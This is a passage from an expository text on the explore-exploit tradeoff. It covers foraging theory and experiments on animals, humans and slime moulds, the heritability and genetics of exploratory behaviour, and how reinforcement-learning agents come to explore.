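Slivkins and colleagues extended their result from slot machines to problems with almost any kind of additional feedback, including tasks where each attempt is a sequence of actions, as long as the agent's finite list of models includes the true one. In these problems, a greedy system is sure to avoid permanent failure only if there are no decoys. A system that cannot rule out decoys needs another source of information, such as its own exploration, variety in its cases or the results of others who chose differently. If it has only a few choices left to make,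 it may still do better to accept the risk of being wrong.

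## Whether animals, people and simple organisms behave as if they face the tradeoff

Animals have to find food without knowing in advance where the best of it is, and biologists have long tested how well they do this. The results are hard to interpret because an animal may leave one source of food for another without learning anything from the move. The best-known theory of when to leave, for example, applies even to an animal that has nothing left to learn.

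### When to leave a patch of food

Charnov (1976), in *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem*, asked how long an animal should stay in a patch that yields less food the longer it feeds there. The animal gets little food for its time if it stays too long, and spends too much time travelling between patches if it leaves too early.

Let g(t) be the food an animal gains in t minutes in a patch, and let τ be the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, the animal's average intake is

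R = g(t) / (t + τ).

At the best leaving time, staying slightly longer or shorter makes no difference to R, so its derivative is zero. This gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ).

The left side is the rate at which the animal is gaining food from the patch at that moment, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. The animal should therefore leave when its current rate falls to the average for its environment.

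Suppose a bird finds 16 berries in its first minute in a bush and half as many in each minute after that.

| Minutes in each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute if travel takes 2 minutes | Berries per minute if travel takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5.33 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 24 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 28 | 5.60 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 30 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

When travel takes 2 minutes, the bird should leave after 2 minutes, because a third minute would bring only 4 berries and it averages 6 per minute. When travel takes 6 minutes, it should stay for the third minute.

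The rule also applies to patches of different quality. If every second bush holds half as many berries and travel between bushes takes two minutes, the bird does best by spending two minutes in each rich bush and one in each poor bush, for an average of 4.57 berries a minute. It then leaves both kinds of bush when the next minute there would bring 4 berries.

The bird in this example knows how many berries each kind of bush holds and how far away the next one is. It leaves because it knows that travelling to a fresh bush will bring a higher reward than staying, so it is still exploiting, although Mehlhorn and colleagues describe the theorem as perhaps the most prominent model of the switch from exploiting to exploring. Patch leaving involves exploration only if the animal is uncertain about its surroundings and leaves partly to find out more.

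### Gerbils and people in shrinking patches

Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) gave humans and gerbils similar versions of this problem in *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*. The 42 people in the final analysis searched a screen for targets, such as blue circles among other shapes, and earned money for each target that still held a reward. Each screen had 40 targets. At the start, 100, 75 or 50 percent of them held rewards, and participants were not told the percentage. Each find also removed rewards from other targets, so after five finds the chance of a reward fell to 37 percent of its starting value. Participants could move to a new screen whenever they liked, but moving took 3.5 seconds, or about 5.75 seconds for those in a brain scanner.

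The 18 gerbils, which were on restricted food, poked their noses into two food spouts 36 centimetres apart. The chance of a pellet started at one of the same three levels and fell with each poke. Switching spouts started a new patch.

| Starting chance of reward | Time people stayed | Rewards people found | Time gerbils stayed | Rewards gerbils found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.1 s | 5 | 13.7 s | 2 |
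| 75% | 40.6 s | 8 | 16.8 s | 3 |
| 100% | 45.6 s | 11 | 21.0 s | 4 |

Both species stayed longer and found more in better patches, so neither left after a fixed time or a fixed number of rewards. Güldener and colleagues divided the people into two halves by how long they kept searching after their last find. The more persistent half searched for another 10.4 seconds on average. By then their rate of finding rewards was well below their overall average of about one every 6 seconds, so they stayed too long by Charnov's rule. The other half gave up after 4.1 seconds on average, which fitted the rule in the medium and poor patches but was too early in the best ones. Gerbils tended to leave slightly early.

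We learn more by asking whether the foragers used each reward as evidence about the patch. Each find leaves less to collect, but it also suggests that the patch is good. If the three kinds of patch are equally likely, finding a reward at the first target raises the probability of the best kind from 1/3 to 4/9, and finding none rules that kind out. A forager that takes this into account should tend to stay longer after a find.

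People stayed longer in patches where they found more rewards, but this could be because staying longer produces more rewards. Güldener and colleagues therefore simulated foragers whose rewards depended only on the time they spent in a patch and the starting chance of reward. Each extra reward went with about 2.1 extra seconds in the patch in the simulation, compared with 3.4 to 3.7 seconds for real people, which suggests that finding rewards did lead people to stay longer. For gerbils, the real figure of 3.4 to 4.5 seconds was below the simulated 5.5, so the comparison did not support the same conclusion. Most of the gerbils' data fitted a simpler rule, in which the animal leaves after a set time without food and restarts the clock at each reward.

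The difference may come from the tasks rather than the species. Every poke reduced a gerbil's chances, while only successful finds reduced a person's. The gerbils also had 20 daily sessions, whereas the people had two practice screens.

Neither task gave the forager much reason to explore. Each new patch was good, medium or poor at random, so what a gerbil learned at a spout did not help it predict the next visit. It could learn how good patches were on average, but it did so simply by feeding. The study measures how well foragers respond to changing payoffs, not whether they would give up food to learn something.

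### Great tits with two feeding places

A choice between two lasting sources of food is a better test, because information about either source stays useful. In *Test of Optimal Sampling by Foraging Great Tits* (1978), Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor offered great tits two unfamiliar feeding places, one more profitable than the other. According to Bean and colleagues (1999), the birds sampled both, then fed almost exclusively at one. Bean and colleagues also point out that an animal looking for the best feeding place must feed at worse ones for a while.

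How long a bird should sample depends on how many visits it has left. Suppose one place gives food on 40 percent of visits and another on 10 percent, and a bird tries both equally often before committing to the one that gave more food. If it has 50 visits in all, it loses the least food on average by sampling each place 6 times. With 500 visits, it should sample each about 19 times. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) reports that the great tits performed close to the optimum predicted by the experimenters' own model.

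A bird can come close to the optimum without calculating it or estimating how uncertain it is. Suppose a bird alternates between two places, tracks only the difference in meals, and commits as soon as one place has given it three more than the other. If the places give food on 50 and 0 percent of visits, it commits after an average of 6 visits to each. At 40 and 10 percent it takes about 10 visits to each, and at 30 and 20 percent about 20. The bird samples longer when the choice is harder, as a good planner would.

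If the two birds had more visits left, the planner would sample more, while the counting bird would carry on as before. An experimenter who compares animals only with the optimal plan can miss this difference. Reid and colleagues note that earlier bandit studies of pigeons, great tits and sticklebacks made only that comparison. In their own study, they tested a range of simpler rules against the behaviour of an organism without neurons.

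### A single cell with two arms

Reid and colleagues tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a large single cell that spreads over the forest floor in search of food. They placed a piece of it between two arms, each a strip 31 millimetres long made of 1-millimetre blocks. Some blocks were plain agar jelly and the others contained oats. In the basic version, one arm had 4 blocks with oats and the other had 8. They counted the arm whose end the cell reached first as its choice. Reaching an end could take up to 48 hours.

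In other versions the arms had 8 and 16 food blocks, or 11 and 16, and the food was evenly spaced or placed at random. In the hardest version both arms had 8 food blocks, but one arm had twice as much oat in total. In every version with unequal arms, significantly more than half of the cells reached the end of the better arm first.

When one arm had 4 blocks of food and the other had 8, the cells explored both arms for about 7 blocks if the food was evenly spaced and about 11 if it was random. In many of the random arrangements, the worse arm had more food near the start, yet the cells still usually ended up on the better one, so they were not simply following the first food they found. When the two arms were equally good, the cells explored both equally.

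Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules by how well each predicted the cells' movements. The rules ranged from repeating the last move to the Gittins index, and they included moving towards food in the next block and matching the probability that each arm was the better one, as Thompson had proposed. The best fit was a rule that only counts successes:

chance of extending to the right = R / (R + L),

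where R and L are the numbers of food blocks the cell has found on the right and left, plus one each.

Suppose a cell has found five food blocks on the right and one on the left. The rule gives it a 6/8, or 75 percent, chance of extending to the right next, whether it has tried one block on the left or ten. An agent that wanted to learn about the left arm would know almost nothing about it after one block, but after ten it would have good evidence that food was scarce there. The rule doesn't count blocks without food, so it represents neither the average payoff of an arm nor the uncertainty about it.

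Even so, the rule performed well compared with the best achievable result. It gives each arm some chance of being chosen at first, and that chance rises with success, so the cell gathers evidence from both arms before one dominates. Whether this counts as exploration depends on the definition. The cell's early movements provide information that improves its later choices, but the rule doesn't favor arms the cell has little information about.

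Reid and colleagues always put oats in the first block on each arm so that every cell would try both sides. Their results therefore show what a cell does with information from two options, but provide less evidence about whether it would seek out an option that offered no early reward.

### Other reasons for trying something else

Animals with brains also have reasons to switch that are unrelated to information, such as hunger. Mehlhorn and colleagues describe evidence that animals using more energy than they take in tend to prefer risky options, and they call this exploring. But a hungry animal can prefer a risky option without giving up anything to learn. Suppose a bird needs 10 seeds to survive the night. One feeding place always gives 8 seeds, and the other gives 16 or none with equal chance. The bird should choose the second place even if it knows both perfectly, because 8 seeds are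 too few to survive.

Mehlhorn and colleagues suggest that people in some experiments sometimes switch between options just to relieve boredom. In these studies, participants choose thousands of times between two keys, and they would earn the most by always pressing the one that pays more often.

People may also switch options because they think payoffs could change over time. Reid and colleagues mention the common view that this is why people keep checking an option that used to be worse. Such checking looks like a mistake to an experimenter who knows the payoffs are fixed, but it may be sensible exploration for someone who isn't sure that they are.

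Whether behavior looks like exploration or exploitation again depends on the scale of description, as it did with the hummingbird that moves between flowers within one meadow. It also depends on the period observed, because a longer record may show that someone who seemed to pick at random over a few choices was searching systematically. Mehlhorn and colleagues also cite a model by Vul, Goodman and others in which a person gathers too little information to make the best single decision but does better overall by making more decisions.

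Mehlhorn and colleagues conclude that exploration and exploitation are best seen as the two ends of a continuum. This view fits the many choices that bring both information and reward, but observers still need to find out why the agent chose as it did. To call a choice exploratory, they have to know which options the agent was choosing between, what it already knew about them and how long it could use the results, all of which an experimenter can control.

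### The horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) studied human participants in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore-Exploit Dilemma*. In their "horizon task", people play many short games, each with two new slot machines that pay varying numbers of points around a fixed average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. The participant then gets either one free choice or six, and knows from the start which it will be.

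In ordinary bandit experiments, people tend to play the machine that seems better, so the machine they know least about usually also looks worse. If they avoid it, the experimenter cannot tell whether they dislike its payoffs or don't care about the missing information. The horizon task solves this problem by dictating the first plays. In some games, the experimenter assigns three plays to one machine and one to the other, so the less familiar machine can look either better or worse.

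The task separates directed exploration, which means seeking out the less familiar option, from random exploration, which means choosing partly at random. Random exploration sometimes leads the agent to pick an option that looks worse, whether or not it is less familiar.

| | Games used | What the experimenter measures in the first free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | Three plays of one machine, one of the other | How much more often people pick the less familiar machine when they have six choices left instead of one |
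| Random exploration | Two plays of each machine | How much more often people pick the machine with the lower average when they have six choices left instead of one |

Suppose one machine has averaged 60 points over three plays and the other gave 55 on its only play. A player with one choice left can't use anything they learn from it, so they should normally choose the first machine. With six choices left, they may do better to try the second, because if it turns out to give 70, they can keep playing it. The planner in the earlier two-round example had the same reason to try an unknown arm that looked slightly worse than a sure one.

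Participants showed both kinds of exploration. With six choices left, they picked the less familiar machine more often than with one left, and their choices between equally familiar machines were more variable. The comparison is between first free choices made after the same kind of dictated plays, so a general liking for novelty or a constant level of carelessness would affect both kinds of game equally and cannot explain the difference.

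The evidence is stronger for directed exploration than for random exploration. People might choose more variably in the longer games to learn more, but they might also take less care over a choice they can correct later. If the machines differ by 10 points, a wrong choice loses 10 points in either game, but in a six-choice game that is a smaller share of the total, and the player can switch on the next turn. Random choice counts as exploration only if it serves learning, and the task cannot fully establish that it does.

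Evidence from the brain supports treating directed and random exploration as separate processes. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A Causal Role for Right Frontopolar Cortex in Directed, but Not Random, Exploration*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area at the front of the brain while people did the horizon task. This reduced directed exploration but not random exploration, which would be hard to explain if a single mechanism produced both.

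### A shared problem or a shared mechanism

Gerbils, great tits, people and slime moulds all respond to differences in payoff. Great tits, people and slime moulds have also tried both of two lasting options before concentrating on one. Reid and colleagues draw from such similarities the "compelling notion" that most or all biological systems share deep principles of decision making.

Reid and colleagues also describe the slime mould's body, which consists of many small units that pulse rhythmically. A unit that senses food pulses faster and makes its neighbours do the same, and fluid then flows towards the food. In most models of vertebrate decision making, by contrast, groups of neurons build up evidence for competing options until one group reaches a threshold. Reid and colleagues suggest that competition between distant parts of the slime mould's cell may play a similar role, but they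 did not measure this.

Other work on organisms without brains is also cautious. *Decision Making in Plants* treats the likeness between plants, bacteria and organisms such as slime moulds as a functional analogy, meaning that they do similar things regardless of mechanism. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* raises the question of whether such different organisms arrived independently at similar ways of organizing decisions.

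Facing the same problem could by itself make these species behave similarly. Any forager that finds two lasting food sources of unknown quality will usually eat more if it tries both and then concentrates on the better one. Natural selection or individual learning could produce this pattern in many ways, just as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast through water. The rules that best fit the data differ between species. A rule based on the time since the last reward describes most of the gerbils, and a count of successes describes the slime mould. Neither rule includes anything like people's preference for the less familiar machine when they have more choices left.

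The spread across species is therefore good evidence that the tradeoff arises in many natural situations and that an organism can handle it without a brain. It is much weaker evidence that all organisms are disposed to seek information. The experimenters chose the species and the payoffs, kept the gerbils short of food, and put oats at the start of both arms available to the slime mould. Of these experiments, only the horizon task shows directly that the value of future information changes a choice. Researchers could test animals similarly by training them on sessions of different lengths and checking whether they sample the less known option more at the start of long sessions.

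## How much of an animal's exploration is inherited

A great tit that samples two feeding places before settling on one could have inherited the habit, learned it, or both. "Innate" could mean that every great tit develops the habit without learning, or that some birds explore more than others because their genes differ. Biologists have much better evidence on the second claim, because they can breed highly exploratory animals together and test the offspring.

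### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences between its members. Van Oers (2003), in *On the Genetics of Avian Personalities*, defines it as

h² = V_A / V_P,

where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_A is the part that comes from the separate effects of genes added together.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that comes from genetic differences. If scores on an exploration test have a variance of 10 in some population of birds, and genetic differences contribute 5 of it, the heritability is 0.5. This figure describes differences among the birds, not how much of each bird's exploring comes from its genes. It also depends on the environment. If the next generation grows up in nearly identical conditions, so that the environment contributes 1 to the variance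 instead of 5, the heritability rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, even though genetic differences still contribute 5.

A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have a heritability of zero. Van Oers describes work, published in 1909, in which Johannsen bred pure lines of self-fertilizing beans. Beans from the same line still differed in size, but only because they had grown in different conditions, so the heritability of size within a line was zero. Similarly, if every bird in a species inherited the same strong urge to explore, the heritability of exploring would be zero.

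The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, whom van Oers quotes, thought one should ask how much of the difference between individuals comes from genes and how much from environment. He called the question of which matters more "fallacious and misleading", because no organism can develop without both.

### Great tits bred to explore fast or slowly

The best-known breeding experiment on exploration began with 81 great tit nestlings that the biologist Pieter Drent and his colleagues took from the wild in 1993 and reared by hand. At about 40 days old, each bird entered an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees. It scored 10 if it reached four trees within a minute and 0 if it hadn't reached four within ten minutes. The researchers also put a penlight battery and a pink rubber toy in the bird's own cage on separate days and recorded how readily it approached each one. The combined score ran from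 0 to 20, according to *Epigenetics of Animal Personality*, which used birds from the same experiment.

Nine pairs of high scorers founded a "fast" line and nine pairs of low scorers a "slow" line. In each later generation, the researchers bred the fastest birds of the fast line and the slowest of the slow line. To keep upbringing from causing differences between the lines, they gave the eggs to wild foster mothers and mixed chicks from both lines in the same nests a day after hatching. From the age of ten days, people reared the chicks in mixed groups.

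*Realized heritability of personalities in the great tit* (Drent, van Oers and van Noordwijk, 2003) reports a heritability of 54 ± 5 percent after four generations of selection. This figure is the offspring's distance from the average as a percentage of their parents' distance from it. If the selected parents scored 4 points above average, their offspring would be expected to score about 2.2 points above it. In tests of 15 wild pairs and their hand-reared young, the offspring also resembled their parents.

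The design rules out most effects of upbringing, but not all of a mother's non-genetic effects on her chicks. For example, the hormones in the egg yolk might affect them.

It is less clear that the score measures exploration in the sense of choosing an option to learn from it. *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity* points out that unfamiliar rooms and objects probably intimidate the birds, and that fast explorers also tend to take more risks and behave more aggressively. A bird that rushes from tree to tree may simply be less afraid, and it may learn less about each tree than a slower bird. The experiment therefore shows that great tits inherit differences in how they respond to unfamiliar things. These differences probably affect how much the birds explore, but they are not the same as a desire for information.

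The 54 percent figure also doesn't apply to all great tits. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* found that the heritability of exploration in a wild population falls rapidly during the first year of life, as different genetic effects become important. *Individual-level personality influences social foraging and collective behaviour in wild birds* gives the repeatability of exploration scores in wild great tits as 0.34, meaning that lasting differences between birds account for about a third of the variation. Inherited differences are normally part of these lasting differences, so heritability in that population is probably no higher than 0.34.

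Estimates of how heritable exploration is depend on which variation the researcher counts, even within one dataset. *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder* reports that the heritability of exploring a new environment is 0.17 as a share of all variation in behaviour, but 0.65 as a share of only the lasting differences between individuals. For exploring new objects, heritability is close to zero by either measure. *Consistent variations in personality traits and their potential for genetic improvement* found a heritability of only 0.08 for an exploration score in a parasitic wasp. These results give no reason to expect a single heritability figure for exploration across animals.

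### Genes that affect when an animal moves on

In 1997, Osborne and colleagues traced a natural difference in how fruit flies forage to a single gene, called *foraging*, which encodes an enzyme that helps pass signals inside cells. Larvae with the "rover" version of the gene travel further on a patch of food and move between patches more often than larvae with the "sitter" version. The difference appears only when food is present (Sokolowski, Kaun and colleagues, 2006, in *Abstracts of the Fifth International Symposium on Molecular Insect Science*), so it can't be explained simply by rovers crawling faster.

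Rovers and sitters from the wild might differ in other genes too, so researchers also use a mutant strain, made from rovers, that differs from them only in the *foraging* gene. *Natural Variation in the Thermotolerance of Neural Function and Behavior* describes these mutants as sitters and reports that, like natural sitters, they have lower activity of the enzyme. Changing one gene is therefore enough to turn a rover into a sitter.

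These flies inherit a degree of flexibility as well as a tendency to move. *Adaptation of Drosophila larva foraging in response to changes in food resources* found that larvae of both types adjust their movements to the quality and distribution of food, and that the gene affects how much they adjust. The gene therefore doesn't fix how far a larva will travel. In adult flies, *The Drosophila foraging Gene Mediates Adult Plasticity and Gene–Environment Interactions in Behaviour* found that rovers respond more strongly than sitters to changes in their food for most of the traits it measured.

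Several genes can combine to influence exploration, as in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In *Catecholamine receptor polymorphisms affect decision-making in C. elegans* (2011), Bendesky, Tsunozaki and colleagues filmed worms on small lawns of the bacteria they eat. Worms of the standard laboratory strain left the lawn about once every 100 minutes, while those of a strain from Hawaiian pineapple fields left every 5 or 6 minutes.

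To find the genes responsible, the researchers tested 91 lines descended from crosses between the two strains, each with a different mixture of their DNA. The results suggested that several genes contribute, because 58 lines rarely left, 6 to 10 left about as often as the Hawaiian worms, and 23 were in between. If one gene were responsible, the lines should have fallen into two groups, one like each parent strain.

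One of these genes is *tyra-3*, which codes for a receptor that detects chemical signals similar to adrenaline. When Bendesky and colleagues gave Hawaiian worms a stretch of DNA from the laboratory strain that included this gene, the worms left about half as often. The receptor acts in two types of sensory neuron that respond to signs of food, one that encourages leaving and one that discourages it. The laboratory version of the gene is more active, and it appears to weaken the first type and strengthen the second.

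The same piece of DNA had no detectable effect in worms that had the laboratory version of another gene, *npr-1*. On a thinner lawn, *tyra-3* made a difference only in worms with the laboratory version of *npr-1*. All the worms left thin lawns more often than thick ones. How much *tyra-3* contributes to exploration therefore depends on the worm's other genes and on how much food there is.

Bendesky and colleagues treat leaving the lawn as a decision between exploiting and exploring, although an animal can leave a patch without seeking information.

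### Individuals, sexes and ages

Animals of the same species can differ consistently in how they forage even without selective breeding. Patrick, Pinaud and Weimerskirch (2017) tracked 276 wandering albatrosses by satellite for *Boldness predicts an individual's position along an exploration–exploitation foraging trade‐off*. Birds that stayed longer in a feeding area also searched larger areas and landed more often in each. The researchers placed these birds towards the exploitation end of a scale and birds with smaller areas and shorter stays towards the exploration end. A bird's position on the scale had a repeatability of 0.40.

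Boldness was also scored, by how strongly a nesting bird reacted to an approaching person. Bolder birds were nearer the exploration end of the scale, but the association was weak and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The heritability of boldness in this population is about 0.24, so inherited boldness probably explains only a small part of the differences in foraging. The explorer and exploiter labels are open to question, because the birds classed as exploiters made longer trips and flew further from the colony. Neither age nor sex affected a bird's overall position on the scale.

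Murrell, Legaria and colleagues (2026) found a sex difference in a study of 136 laboratory mice, *Sex differences in exploration–exploitation strategies during home-cage decision making*. They put a feeder with two holes in each mouse's cage. Poking one hole produced a food pellet and poking the other a ten-second delay, and the holes swapped roles after every 20 pellets. After getting a pellet, males returned to the same hole 82 percent of the time and females 77.1 percent. The rates varied enough within each sex that a randomly chosen male would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen female only about two times in three.

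Returning more often helped the males slightly, and they chose the correct hole 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for females. When the better hole gave food only 80 percent of the time and the worse one 20 percent, males still returned more often after a reward, but both sexes chose the better hole 59.1 percent of the time.

Murrell and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs about 30 mice of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the sexes. With 10 of each, a common number in such research, the chance is about 20 percent. This may explain why some earlier studies found more exploitation in males, some found more in females, and some found no difference. Murrell and colleagues also acknowledge that males might return more often because they learn at a different rate, respond more strongly to rewards or tend to repeat themselves.

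All the mice came from a single inbred strain and were almost genetically identical apart from their sex chromosomes. Mice of the same sex still differed from one another, so much of the variation had causes other than genetic differences.

In humans, the tendency to explore seems to change with age. Giron and colleagues (2023) studied people aged 5 to 55 and found that their ways of exploring changed quickly in childhood and levelled off in adulthood. *Foraging across the life span* (Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski, 2013) compared people in their twenties with people of about 70 on two tasks, catching fish in a series of virtual ponds and searching for words in jumbled letters. They could move to a new pond or puzzle whenever they liked, but each move involved a delay.

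Older adults waited longer than younger adults after their last find before moving on. At any given moment, they were about 9 percent less likely to leave a pond and 13 percent less likely to leave a puzzle. Mata and colleagues describe two possible reasons. Older people have fewer years to use what they learn, so exploring less may be sensible, or ageing may impair the brain systems that control exploration.

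The results don't clearly support either explanation. Everyone had 40 minutes for each version of a task, so older people didn't have a shorter horizon within it. In one word experiment, how much future participants said they felt they had did not reliably predict when they left. Slower mental processing was associated with longer waits only among older adults doing the word puzzles. The comparison also can't separate the effects of aging from those of belonging to a different generation.

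### What evolves and what is learned

If animals inherit some of their tendency to explore, natural selection can shape it. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026) simulated how this might happen in a forager that also has to watch for predators.

Each simulated animal chooses among eight foods of unknown quality. It lives for up to 1,000 rounds, and halfway through, the quality of every food changes. An animal that is still learning about food pays less attention to predators, which triples its risk of being eaten in that round. It can also stop learning and eat the same food out of habit, which leaves it free to watch for predators. When it notices a reliable sign that the environment has changed, it starts learning again.

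The animal begins with the same estimate for every food and nearly always eats the one with the highest estimate. After each meal, it updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

Animals that collected more food before they died had more offspring, and the offspring inherited their settings with occasional mutations. After hundreds of thousands of generations, the learning rate settled at 0.90 and the initial estimate at 9.36, although the average food gave a reward of only about 1.65.

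Suppose an animal with these settings tries a food and gets a reward of 2. Its estimate for that food falls from 9.36 to about 2.7, so the seven untried foods now look much better. It tries each of them in turn and then returns to the best. The animal is almost entirely greedy, but it explores because it inherited estimates that are far too high.

An animal also inherits how quickly repeated choices build up a habit and the threshold at which the habit takes over. With the values that evolved, the habit takes over after the animal chooses the same food about six times in a row. In one example from the simulation, an animal settled on a food after 14 rounds.

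The best settings depended on how much the reward from each food varied from meal to meal.

| Inherited setting | Value when rewards varied little | Value when rewards varied a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate of every food | 11.80 | 5.73 |
| Learning rate | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Speed of habit formation | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Habit threshold | 0.62 | 0.59 |

When rewards varied a lot, one meal was a poor guide to a food's quality. Animals therefore evolved to change their estimates less after each meal and took about three times as long to form a habit.

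In this model, an animal inherits a way of exploring that evolution has shaped, and uses it during its own life to learn which food is best. It could not inherit a preference for the best food, because the quality of the foods changes at random.

About 84 percent of the animals that formed and broke habits survived all 1,000 rounds, compared with an expected 62 percent for an animal that never stopped learning. The size of this advantage depends on the predation risk that Leimar and colleagues assumed. Habits also evolved when learning carried no extra risk, but they formed more slowly and were much less beneficial. They probably evolved in that case because an animal that has found good food loses by sampling worse food.

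Switching between learning and habit benefits animals most when conditions stay stable for long periods, foods differ clearly in quality, and there are obvious signs of change. When the environment changes often and learning adds little or no danger, selection favors animals that keep learning over those that form habits.

The simulation shows which of its allowed settings selection would favour, but it doesn't show that real animals have them. Leimar and colleagues started with simulated animals that could all learn, so their model can't explain how that ability first evolved.

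### What selection can change

Inherited traits can change across generations. Selective breeding works only on traits with some heritability, and for the same choice of parents, a more heritable trait changes faster. Because exploration is partly heritable, Drent's group could breed fast- and slow-exploring lines of great tits in four generations.

In the most famous experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959, choosing as parents those that showed the least fear and aggression toward people. Over the following decades, his group produced foxes that sought out human company. Many also had features common in dogs, such as spotted coats and floppy ears, which the researchers attributed to selection for tameness.

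In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had already been selecting foxes for decades. They argued that some of the doglike features existed before Belyaev began his experiment. If they are right, the experiment started with partly domesticated animals and is weak evidence that tameness brings the other features with it. But they accept that selection changed the foxes' behaviour.

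Unintended selection can also change how much animals explore. The version of *npr-1* that keeps worms on their food arose after people began keeping them in laboratories. Bendesky and colleagues think it was probably an adaptation to life there.

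## How exploration arises in trained agents

Designers decide how an artificial agent starts out and how it learns, whereas an animal can inherit a tendency to explore. They can program the agent to explore, or train it on problems where exploring improves performance and see whether it learns to explore.

Exploration during training is different from exploration afterwards. During training, an algorithm uses the results of the agent's actions to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The algorithm needs results from many different actions, so something has to make the agent try them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent may or may not explore when it faces a new problem.

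An agent can explore during training without learning to explore. A robot that learns to leave a maze by making thousands of random turns may end up simply walking the shortest route to the exit, and in a different maze it would follow the same route into a wall. A robot trained on many mazes might instead learn to explore, searching a new maze systematically and going straight to the exit the next time.

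### Randomness during training

The simplest way to vary an agent's actions is the epsilon-greedy rule, which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, state for bandit problems:

- with probability 1 − ε, choose the arm with the highest average payoff so far;
- with probability ε, choose an arm at random.

An agent with a fixed ε keeps losing reward to random choices, but a designer can set ε to zero once training ends. A bigger weakness is that random choices rarely produce a useful sequence of moves. With four possible moves at each step, an agent choosing at random makes a particular sequence of ten moves about once in a million attempts.

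Other agents output a probability for each action instead of an estimated payoff. Designers often keep these agents from settling too early by rewarding policy entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. After each action, the training algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

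(reward − expected reward) × gradient of ln p(a) + β × gradient of H.

The gradient of a quantity is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. The first term makes an action more likely if it did better than expected. The second, the entropy term, pushes the action probabilities back towards equality, and the designer chooses its coefficient, β.

If arms A and B pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, the policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus plays A about 52 percent of the time when the bonus's weight, β, is 1, 73 percent when β is 0.1, and almost always when β is 0.01. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) lowered β from 1 to 0 during training in its bandit experiments. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) set β to 0.003.

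Neither method takes account of what the agent already knows, but curiosity bonuses do. An agent with a β of 0.1 would still play B 27 percent of the time even if it knew both averages exactly. The designer includes the random choices to help the agent learn, but the agent doesn't choose B in order to learn from the result.

### Learning to explore from reward alone

In 2016, Duan's and Wang's groups both showed that an agent can learn to explore without being rewarded for gathering information. Both used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn a new one.

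Both groups used a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. In each trial, the network faced a new task from the same family, such as a bandit problem with new payoffs. It received its last action and the resulting reward, and it kept its memory until the trial ended. Training adjusted the weights to increase total reward over the whole trial. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective, because an agent that learns about its task early can earn more reward later.

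In the earlier two-round problem with a sure arm paying 0.52, an agent that tries the unknown arm first and uses the result earns 1.093 on average, compared with 1.04 for playing the sure arm twice. Training on thousands of such problems therefore favours weights that make the agent explore. This advantage depends on three conditions:

- **Memory.** An agent that can't remember the first result can't use it in the second round, so it does best to play the sure arm twice.
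- **Repetition.** If each round brings a new unknown arm, the first result has no bearing on the second choice.
- **A long enough horizon.** If training credits each choice only with its own reward, the unknown arm earns 0.5 in the first round against 0.52, so the agent learns to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to give up reward for information. Their problem had eleven arms and five rounds. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the good arm changed from trial to trial. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good arm. For example, 0.2 meant that the second arm was the good one.

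In the first round, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, and each of the others pays 1.4. The trained agent played the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the first ten arms in turn until one pays 5 would earn an average of 11. The eleventh arm never pays more than the others, so only the information it provides can explain why the agent chose it. Thompson sampling plays only arms that might be the best, so it never plays the eleventh.

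Duan and colleagues compared the average total reward of their trained network with that of standard methods on bandits whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Arms | Rounds | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 413.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

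The network did about as well as the Gittins index on the smaller problems but fell behind on the largest. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins agent's choices, it earned as much reward as the Gittins agent. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it.

### How close trained agents come to a perfect planner

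Mikulik and colleagues studied bandit problems simple enough for them to compute the best strategy. They trained ten networks on each of four kinds of two-armed bandit, with 20 rounds per trial. After training, the networks earned almost exactly as much as a Bayesian planner using Gittins indices.

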